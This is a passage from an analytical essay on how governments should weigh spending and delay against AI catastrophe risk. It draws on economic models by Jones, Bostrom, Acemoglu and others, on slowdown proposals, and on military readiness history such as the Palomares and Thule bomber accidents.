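Jones's baseline assumes that the risk with no spending (δ₀) is 1% and that the share of it money can remove (φ) is one half. How quickly money removes that share is measured by α, and Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

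Nobody has measured how much spending reduces this risk, and the right amount to spend depends heavily on it. Before solving the model, Jones cautiously estimates that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP. In the model's baseline, the same increase reduces the risk by 0.275% of its level, more than 27 times the cautious estimate.

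Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing δ₀ at random from 0% to 2% and φ from zero to one, and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which run is closest to the truth, so the average is not a recommended budget. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

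It is best to spend nothing when the first dollar does less good than consuming it would. Jones gives an approximate test, which is to multiply three things:

- the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate
- the number of years in which to spend
- the value of the lives that the removable risk would cost on average, in years of GDP

If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

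The model therefore has its own break-even probability, which is about 0.24% for the decade without Jones's approximation and with the other baseline numbers unchanged. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.05% a decade, and on that estimate the country should spend nothing. The AI experts' 3% comes to nearly 0.4% a decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP. People who agree on the total risk can still disagree about the budget if they expect the danger at different times. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% fell within the coming decade, for example, their estimate would also justify spending about 5%.

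### If the spending can backfire

Jones assumes that more spending always reduces risk, so at worst the money is wasted. But safety money can pay for research that also makes models more capable, or train people who later leave to build them. A large government programme might also pressure a rival country to hurry.

We can extend Jones's model by assuming that spending reduces the existing risk but also adds a fixed amount of new risk for every 10% of GDP spent. For comparison, the first 10% of GDP removes 0.25 percentage points of risk in Jones's baseline.

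| Risk added by each 10% of GDP | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 8% |
| 0.2 percentage points | About 3% |
| 0.27 percentage points or more | Zero |

These amounts of added risk are only illustrations, but a fairly modest one halves the best budget. With 0.1 points of added risk, each dollar spent beyond about 18% of GDP also makes extinction more likely, and Jones's original answer of 15.8% is not far below that level.

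Even a small chance that spending will backfire can matter. The country should spend nothing if the harm from the first dollars cancels at least about three-quarters of their benefit. That seems very unlikely for a programme of well-understood measures, like better locks on laboratories, but it is easier to imagine for a crash programme that has to find uses for hundreds of billions of dollars in its first year.

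### Starting from a list of measures

Jones doesn't say what 15.8% of US GDP, nearly $5 trillion a year, would buy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, begin with things the US government could fund over the next decade. Their list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a system that checks wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it all to cost less than $400bn. Their itemised costs come to about $320bn, of which roughly $300bn is for biological threats and at most $10bn for AI.

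Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the decade. They assume their measures would reduce it by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7m, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit is $646bn, well above the cost.

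The estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they don't defend either figure in detail. With their other numbers unchanged, the measures would break even at about 0.06 points. But they chose most of the other numbers to make their own case harder, and they left out lives saved abroad.

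They have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32bn a year, more than the measures cost. This argument doesn't require estimating the probability of something that has never happened. Many of the same vaccines and masks would also help if someone used AI to start a pandemic, so a government can prepare for that threat without first settling how likely it is.

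The AI research has no such second use, but it is cheap. At Shulman and Thornley's values, $10bn would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk by one chance in 65,000. Good research could plausibly do that, but the government should put some effort into choosing well, because badly chosen research could plausibly increase the risk by as much.

### Several threats at once

AI is one of many things that could go badly wrong. Martin and Pindyck show that when precautions are expensive, it can be a mistake to check each threat separately and pay for every precaution whose benefit exceeds its cost.

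In their simplest example, two catastrophes will happen unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. People would give up 40% to avert one of them, so each looks worth averting on its own. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because people who have already made one large sacrifice find the next one more painful. The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

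A government deciding which catastrophes to avert generally has to compare every possible combination, because starting with the most worthwhile precaution and working down the list can miss the best plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. A government that could avert only one should choose the first, but if it can avert more than one, its best plan is to avert the second and third but not the first.

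Martin and Pindyck tried this with rough numbers for seven threats, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Each was worth averting when they considered it separately, but when they considered all seven together, climate change and earthquakes were not. When they assumed that people dislike large losses more strongly, climate change became worth averting, while bioterrorism and storms no longer were. So which threats to prioritize can depend on an attitude to risk that officials rarely discuss.

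This matters little for a $10bn research programme, which is tiny compared with the US economy. It matters a great deal for spending on the scale Jones considers, because Jones's model contains only one catastrophe. Small precautions can also add up. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces a large number of small threats, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert only 17 of them. A laboratory could similarly use up too much of its engineers' time if it adopts every safety check that seems worthwhile by itself.

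### Losses without a limit

So far L has been a definite number. For the worst AI threats, some people would say that no number is large enough.

Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can confidently set a limit on the loss. Suppose a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion costs $10bn on average. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion adds another $10bn, a 0.01% chance of losing $100 trillion adds another, and so on forever, so the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about a catastrophe can produce an infinite expected loss of this kind, a result he called the dismal theorem.

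If the expected loss is infinite, any precaution that removes a fixed share of it is worth any price. This doesn't help an official choose between precautions, because all of them look infinitely good. If a precaution also has a tiny chance of causing an infinite loss, the official has to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no defined answer.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Another reply is that losses have a limit, because people alive today cannot lose more than their lives and everything they own. At $10m each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, which is enormous but finite. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would want a higher limit.

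Even a finite loss of that size makes small probabilities important, including the probability that a precaution itself causes extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of that adds $3.3bn to D. It would be unfair for an official to count the remote catastrophes a precaution might prevent but ignore those it might cause.

Weitzman's worry still applies in a milder form, because the answer depends on where the official sets the limit. In the cyberattack example, raising L from $1,000bn to $10,000bn reduces the break-even probability from 2.25% to 0.225%. The official should repeat the calculation with a higher limit to see whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision depends on a guess about the very worst outcomes.

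### Rules that leave out the probability

Since probabilities are hard to estimate, some officials have preferred rules that don't need them. After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a 1% chance of terrorists getting help to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the one percent doctrine.

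In the cyberattack example, a threat with a 1% chance would make the programme worth $4bn, so an official shouldn't accept $9bn in cost and damage to get it. An official who followed the doctrine would value the same programme at $400bn. The doctrine also gives no way to set priorities, because it treats threats with a 1% chance and a 60% chance as equally certain.

Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who objects that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity. Similarly, there may be a 1% chance that releasing an AI model leads to a disastrous cyberattack, and a 1% chance that withholding it stops defenders from preventing one. The doctrine would require the government to treat both outcomes as certain.

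Jones argues that a 1% chance can be enough to justify acting. This idea is sensible and close to the doctrine, but Jones multiplies the loss by 1% before deciding how much to spend, which the doctrine does not do.

The precautionary principle is older and comes in several versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The cost-loss rule is compatible with that, since it doesn't require certainty either. Under a stronger version, nobody should go ahead with an activity that looks dangerous until they have shown it to be safe. Probably no AI company could meet that standard, because it would have to prove before releasing a new model that the model could not cause a catastrophe.

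The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. If the company has to prove that releasing a model is safe, a regulator should have to prove that blocking it is safe, and probably no regulator could do that either. Taken literally, the strong principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the vivid ones. For example, Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that the delays and costs of airport security led enough Americans to drive instead of fly to cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

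A supporter of the strong principle could reply that the two risks are not equal, because a few months without a new model is a much smaller harm than a catastrophe. That is often true, but the break-even formula already includes the sizes of the two harms, as D and L. The better reply is that a company can release a delayed model next year, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. The formula leaves out this difference because it assumes the official has only one chance to decide.

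## Preparing now or waiting for better evidence

An official who can decide again next year may do better to wait. By then, a laboratory trial or several small incidents may have shown how serious the threat is, and the official may have avoided paying for an unnecessary programme. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

Waiting only makes sense if the evidence is likely to improve. It is most useful when preparation can't be undone, as when a government spends $5bn on equipment and can't recover the money if the threat proves imaginary. The better evidence also has to arrive early enough to leave time to mobilize. Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, because a late response can't repair it.

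### Paying for a watch

The emergency programme against the $1,000bn cyberattack costs $9bn, including $4bn of damage done by the programme itself, and would prevent $400bn of losses if the attack happened. If the probability of the attack is 3%, preparing now is worth 0.03 × $400bn − $9bn = $3bn on average.

Suppose the official instead spends $1bn on a team that looks for signs of the attack, and runs the programme only if the team gives a warning. The team raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where no attack is coming. The value of this plan depends mainly on how many real attacks the team detects early enough for the official to act.

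| | 70% of attacks give timely warning | 30% give timely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted | 0.03 × 0.7 × $400bn = $8.40bn | 0.03 × 0.3 × $400bn = $3.60bn |
| Programme after true warnings | 0.03 × 0.7 × $9bn = $0.19bn | 0.03 × 0.3 × $9bn = $0.08bn |
| Programme after false alarms | 0.97 × 0.1 × $9bn = $0.87bn | $0.87bn |
| The watch itself | $1bn | $1bn |
| Net benefit | about $6.3bn | about $1.6bn |

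If w is the share of attacks that give timely warning, the watch is worth $11.73bn × w − $1.87bn. That is about twice as much as preparing now if w is 70%, and about half as much if w is 30%. The two options are worth the same, $3bn, when w is just under 42%.

In the 70% case, the watch is still the better plan even though more than four in five warnings are false. It would remain so unless the team raised false alarms in more than about 48% of threat-free cases, though this threshold ignores alert fatigue.

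A watch is worth paying for only if seeing nothing would change a decision, and in the 30% case it would not. If the team has seen nothing by the last moment for starting the programme, the probability of an attack has fallen only from 3% to about 2.35%. That is still above the break-even probability of 2.25%, so the official should run the programme anyway.

The official can also prepare to respond faster, for instance by signing contracts and drafting legal orders in advance, so that more warnings come in time. Raising the share that do from 30% to 70% would be worth paying up to about $3.3bn for. At that price, preparing now would be just as good. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for a similar kind of preparation. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than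 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People can want these tools to exist even if they disagree about whether to slow down.

Nobody knows the share for AI threats, but it is probably low for a biological attack, which is a reason to have masks and disease surveillance in place beforehand.

### Deciding today or after the next forecast

So far the programme has cost the same whenever the official starts it, but a rushed programme usually costs more. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) describes a weather-forecasting model of this problem, which extends the cost-loss rule to someone organising an outdoor event on a Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday at a cost of C₂, cancel on Friday at a higher cost of C₁, or go ahead and risk a still larger loss, L, if the weather is bad.

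The organiser works backwards. On Friday the ordinary rule applies, and the organiser cancels if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser doesn't yet know what Friday's forecast will be, and needs two estimates. One is a, the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel. The other is b, the probability of bad weather if Friday's forecast is good enough to go ahead. Waiting then costs, on average,

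a × C₁ + (1 − a) × b × L

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday only if C₂ is less than that.

For example, suppose cancelling an event costs $20,000 on Thursday and $30,000 on Friday, and rain costs $100,000 if the event goes ahead. Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Under the ordinary rule the organiser should cancel, since 30% is above 20% ($20,000 ÷ $100,000). But the right choice also depends on how much Friday's forecast is likely to differ from Thursday's. If Friday's forecast has a one-in-four chance of being 90% and a three-in-four chance of being 10%, the expected cost of waiting is ¼ × $30,000 + ¾ × 10% × $100,000 = $15,000. That is less than the $20,000 cost of cancelling on Thursday, so the organiser should wait. If Friday's forecast is equally likely to be 25% or 35%, the expected cost of waiting is $27,500, so the organiser should cancel on Thursday.

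Jewson and colleagues tried the method on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions overall than three simpler schemes, although the best of those beat it for some costs. Messori, Jewson and Scher later urged forecasters to publish how much their forecasts tend to change, in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (2022).

An adviser who tells a minister that an AI threat has a 3% probability should also say how much that figure could change in the next year and what would change it. Unlike a weather office, which can work this out from thousands of old forecasts, the adviser would have to guess, but even a guess is useful.

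### Adopting AI slowly

Delaying AI is also a way to prepare, and potentially the most expensive one. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, but if a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

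A sector should switch when the extra output it gains now is greater than

μ × λ × η × H

where μ is the current belief that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and H is the lasting loss if it were. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch, starting with those where the technology could do least harm.

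In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster, μ, at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser disasters as well. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half of the sectors using AI would be unable to stop, and that the damage in each of those would be one to five times its output. The economy should then take about 40 years to adopt AI fully if it raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

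In the model, a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly, partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

If the initial chance of disaster is 3% and the other numbers stay the same, full adoption would take about 18 years in the first case and 28 in the second. These delays are still long, partly because they are measured from the point when AI is only as productive as the technology it replaces, so waiting gives up little at first.

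The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only through use and so learn nothing by delaying.

Suppose the harm from AI, if it occurs, would be ten times its benefit, and the next period matters 90% as much as this one. Someone who ignored the chance to learn from early adoption would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 10%. In Gans's model, if people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully when the chance of harm is up to about 17%, because they can stop after a bad first period. If they can't reverse it, they should adopt fully only up to about 5.5%, and at 10% they should adopt it in half the economy to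 learn whether it is harmful.

The argument is persuasive for the harms Gans has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, because some of them are hard to study without real users. It is a poor argument for releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen. A laboratory can test for that danger with volunteers, and waiting to learn about it from real use risks an epidemic.

### How long to delay superintelligence

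In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so delaying it could mean more deaths. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they will die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately with a probability x of disaster increases life expectancy if

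(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom next considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk, since the choice is rarely between now and never. Each year of waiting exposes people to about a 2.5% chance of dying from something else, so waiting is worthwhile only while research is reducing the risk of disaster quickly enough to offset that chance.

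| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

With a starting risk of 3%, any delay is worthwhile only if research would cut the risk by more than about 54% a year. But these answers depend on how much people value the distant future. When Bostrom reduced the value of each later year of life by 3%, the best choice for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year changed from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

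Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. That favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before wide release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5% and 1.3 years if it is 20%.

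When researchers can also test the system, the developer should launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom modelled a developer who initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. In the scenario above, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, it shortened the wait by two years and raised the risk slightly.

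Most readers will think it reckless to launch superintelligence with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The policy scores best in the model because the model counts only people alive today, who will all die anyway. For this paper, Bostrom left out the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. In 2003 he argued that if they count, even very long delays can be right as long as they reduce the risk of extinction.

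Adding up life-years also has the strange consequence that a 20% chance of everyone dying counts as no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity. Hardly anyone would agree to those certain deaths, even if the survivors got very long lives. Yet the 20% chance seems worse, since it might leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. The waiting times are best read as showing what people alive today would lose through delay.

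Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If computer hardware keeps improving during the pause, AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. These harms belong in D, and they are a reason to save a pause for when it would reduce the most risk.

### The case for a ten-year slowdown

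The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends waiting much longer. The group is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends badly. In the new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

They do so through a slowdown that each country can verify, in which several companies in several countries develop AI gradually and publish nearly everything about their work except the model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. In an interview titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is probably solvable with enough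 time. He also expects the economy to grow enormously during the slowdown, perhaps doubling every year, so people would not have to wait until 2040 for most of AI's benefits.

If that is right, Bostrom's model overestimates the harm of delay, because some of the medical progress would come anyway. The two also differ less than they seem. In Bostrom's own table, the best delay is 9.4 years for someone who thinks the starting risk is 50% and expects research to reduce it by a tenth each year. With a starting risk of 5% and the same rate of progress, it is best not to wait. Most of the disagreement about a ten-year slowdown therefore comes from different estimates of how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it.

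The plan's weakest point is politics. In a reply to the announcement, one reader said the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China. The reader thought a government that believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen.

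Time may also be short. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast that the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, will happen in 2027 after all. Eight days later it proposed slowing AI by changing what companies use their computing power for. If the forecast is right, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate would come too late, and only measures that governments could adopt within months would help.

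The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, concludes that governments should not wait for a warning. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping all work that advances general AI capabilities, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. People could keep using today's AI, but the halt might last for decades. In the watch calculation, MIRI thinks the share of timely warnings is close to zero and the loss is close to total. An official who accepts both estimates should act now, but one who thinks the danger is a few percent and will probably emerge in stages has a good reason to keep the halt in reserve.

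### Deciding the response in advance

Waiting is less valuable if people don't act when the warning comes, and the watch calculation left out the chance that they may not. If the official follows only half of the warnings, the value of the watch falls from $6.3bn to about $2.7bn, less than the value of preparing now. The two plans are worth the same if the official follows about 55% of the warnings.

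An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this. People agree on the response while the danger is still hypothetical and nobody knows whose product it will stop. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* applies the idea to governments, proposing that China and the United States sign a treaty restricting AI development only if models get too close to being able to cause global threats.

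"Too close" is hard to measure, however. Two governments that had signed such a treaty could look at the same test results and disagree about whether it had come into force. A usable trigger specifies a test, a score and the people who will run the test. For example, the treaty could take effect when novices with a model's help complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without it. But even with a precise trigger, a model could score below the threshold and still help an expert make a weapon.

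A measurable trigger can also come too late. Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build and the relevant ability doubles every four months. The ability will double twice while engineers build the safeguard, so the trigger has to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If researchers test only every four months, the ability could double once more between tests, so the trigger has to be at an eighth. A trigger that low will produce more false alarms. The alternative is to build the safeguard in advance and decide later whether to switch it on.

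Even a well-placed trigger works only if people obey it. The commitment becomes hard to keep just when it applies, because the company has a valuable new model and rivals are about to release theirs. The managers who made the commitment can then find reasons to raise the threshold, and some of those reasons may be good. They will know more than they did when they set it, and a rule based on an outdated test could delay a harmless model for months.

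An outsider will find it hard to tell whether a company revised a threshold for good reasons or for convenience. The difference is easier to see if the company can change a threshold only while none of its models is near it, or if someone with no stake in the release has to approve the change. Both rules give up some flexibility, but if a company can rewrite its promise at any time, nobody else can rely on that promise when deciding how much to prepare.

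## How armed forces stay ready without exhausting themselves

Most armed forces spend most years at peace, but they have to be able to fight at short notice. An army that neglects its readiness may lose the first battles of a war, but keeping every unit ready all the time wears out soldiers and equipment and leaves less money for the weapons the army will need later. In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts divided the problem into three questions that American officers still use: ready for when, ready for what, and ready with which forces?

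A force can do well on one question and badly on another. *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, a US Army strategist's review of the book in The Strategy Bridge, gives the example of Task Force Smith, an American unit that deployed quickly from Japan to Korea in 1950 but was not fit to fight when it arrived. An armoured brigade with top ratings is also a waste of money if no ships can move it for 90 days.

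Betts distinguished what a force can do now, which is operational readiness, from its ability to become ready in time, which is structural readiness. Galvin (2023), in *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'*, a paper from the US Army War College, explains that a brigade short of people and equipment can still be structurally ready if the army can fill the gaps and get it to the battlefield by the date in the war plan. Leaders also need time to make up their minds, so the condition is

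time to decide + time to mobilize ≤ lead time

A brigade that needs 30 days to prepare is ready enough if its leaders will get 40 days' warning and decide to act within ten. With only a week's warning before a war, it would not be ready for the first battles.

### Why readiness today costs strength later

Galvin imagines an army with fifteen brigades whose war plans call for ten. It could keep ten fully ready and neglect the other five, or it could keep the ten 80% ready and able to deploy within 30 days, and spend the savings on modernising the five. The right choice depends on how soon a war is likely.

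Suppose it costs $1bn a year to keep a brigade ready to leave within four days, and $600m to keep it ready to leave within 30. An army that accepted the slower standard for ten brigades would save $20bn over five years. That is a good bargain if a war will come with a month's warning, but nobody can be sure that it will, and spending more money once a crisis has begun can't recover the lost weeks.

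Staying at high readiness also erodes it. A large exercise leaves a brigade with better-trained soldiers but more broken vehicles. Units that stay on alert for long get tired, and Galvin thinks the repeated American deployments against Iraq in the 1990s probably had this effect. Marine Corps University's *Ready or Not* compares full readiness to a runner at the start line, who can't hold that position indefinitely.

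Officials tend to favour what they can count today. In 2021 the heads of the US Air Force and Marine Corps complained, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, that "readiness" had come to mean the number of units available to fight tonight, even if their weapons would be ineffective against a modern enemy. But ratings can also be too pessimistic. *Ready or Not* describes a Marine company that carried out its missions in the 1991 Gulf War, though it would have scored badly. It had a single officer until others joined, and its marines used duct tape to fit old radios into racks made for newer ones.

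Britain made the opposite mistake between the world wars. In 1919 the government told the armed forces to assume in their planning that there would be no major war for ten years. At the time, that was a reasonable judgment of when they would need to be ready. In 1928 ministers made the assumption renew automatically, so the ten years never got shorter. They abandoned it in 1932, seven years before the next major war.

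### Tiers, rotation and reserves

No country can afford to keep its whole army ready, so armies decide which units can take longer to prepare. One method is to sort units into permanent tiers. During the Cold War, American units stationed near the likely front got people, equipment and spare parts first. Units at home had shortages that the army planned to fill when war broke out. Tiers cost less than keeping the whole army at the highest readiness, but the neglected units can deteriorate until they need far more time and money to recover than planned. Defenders of tiers, including the Cato Institute, think critics blame tiers for failures that had other causes.

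A tier can also be as small as a company or platoon. In the 1990s some American divisions kept one unit of that size on constant alert, sometimes in a camp beside the airfield. That unit would go first and only have to cope until the rest of the division arrived.

Armed forces share the burden of readiness by rotating units, which gives each one a rest and a turn with new equipment. In one system that the US Army used, an active brigade was available for 12 months and then spent 24 months recovering, refilling its ranks and training, so the army needed three brigades for every one it kept ready. Reserve units were available for one year in six, so it needed six for each one ready. But rotation leaves most of the force unready at any given moment, and one delay disrupts the whole schedule. If a warship stays at sea too long, it misses its place in the repair yard, and the ships behind it have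 to wait.

Reservists are cheaper because they have civilian jobs for most of the year, but calling them up takes time and permission. In the 1980s the US Army left some of its divisions one brigade short and planned to fill the gap with reservists. This depended on politicians acting as quickly as a war required. When one of these divisions, the 24th Infantry, had to leave for the Gulf, legal and political problems kept its reserve brigade at home, and the army sent a different brigade.

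An army can save even more by keeping only the core of a unit. When the United States built new divisions during the Second World War, it began each with about 170 officers and over a thousand soldiers, less than a tenth of its full strength, and trained them while it found the rest. Some West German battalions in the Cold War consisted of a commander and a handful of soldiers who looked after a full set of equipment. This preserves knowledge and equipment at very low cost, but the unit can do almost nothing on the first day of a war.

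### Alert levels and who may change them

Armed forces also use graded alerts, so that a worried commander doesn't have to choose between normal operations and full mobilization. The American scale, DEFCON (defence readiness condition), runs from 5 in normal times to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Each step has its own preparations, such as recalling people from leave or moving aircraft to other bases. Different commands can be at different levels at the same time. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American forces generally went to DEFCON 3, while Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2.

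Graded alerts help armed forces avoid overreacting to every worrying report, but they work only if everyone understands what each level means. In May 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, was in Paris for a summit and asked for a quiet test of military communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff turned the request into a worldwide DEFCON 3 alert, which the public soon noticed.

A military can let local commanders raise an alert level without letting them lower it. On American bases, which have a separate scale for protection against terrorism, a local commander may go above the level a superior has set but needs the superior's agreement to go below it. This saves time when the person closest to the danger sees it first. It also tends to keep levels high, because no officer wants to have lowered one the day before an attack. An expiry date on raised levels would help, since someone would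 then have to argue for extending them. Britain's ten-year assumption shows how much the default can matter.

### Bombers that never stood down

In the late 1950s American planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground with about fifteen minutes' warning, so Strategic Air Command put many crews on ground alert beside their aircraft. From the early 1960s it also kept some B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, where a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them.

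On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. Three of the B-52's four bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over fields. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover it. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States but left some plutonium behind.

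By then the flights were harder to justify, because the United States had a working missile-warning radar, as well as missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a first strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed ending the flights in 1966, which would have saved $123m a year. The military objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day.

On 21 January 1968, one of the four American bombers then on airborne alert with nuclear weapons caught fire near Thule, a US base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew parachuted to safety and one died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, spreading plutonium as an earlier accident had. Denmark, which governs Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory. Strategic Air Command then stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert but kept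 bombers on ground alert until 1991.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined these operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Thule bomber was circling the base to watch the warning radar there. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had attacked or a cable had failed. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the observer. The evidence would have looked very much like an attack, and could have helped to start the kind of mistaken war the bomber was meant to prevent.

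Sagan also found that the alert of October 1962 led people to take risks. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service with improvised equipment that weakened the safeguards against an unauthorised launch. At Vandenberg in California, the air force went ahead with a scheduled test launch while other missiles at the base carried nuclear warheads. Fighters that took off from Alaska to protect a lost American spy plane carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert.

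None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion. An optimist could credit the safety systems, but Sagan argues that luck played a part, and that the organisations learned less from their near misses than they could have because they often hid them or explained them away. We can't tell how close any single incident came to disaster, but the two crashes were clearly self-inflicted damage. In 1961, when few missiles were safe from attack, the airborne alert may have been worth that risk. By 1966 it probably wasn't, but there was no rule for standing it down, and the flights ended only after a second accident.

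### Israel's choices in 1973

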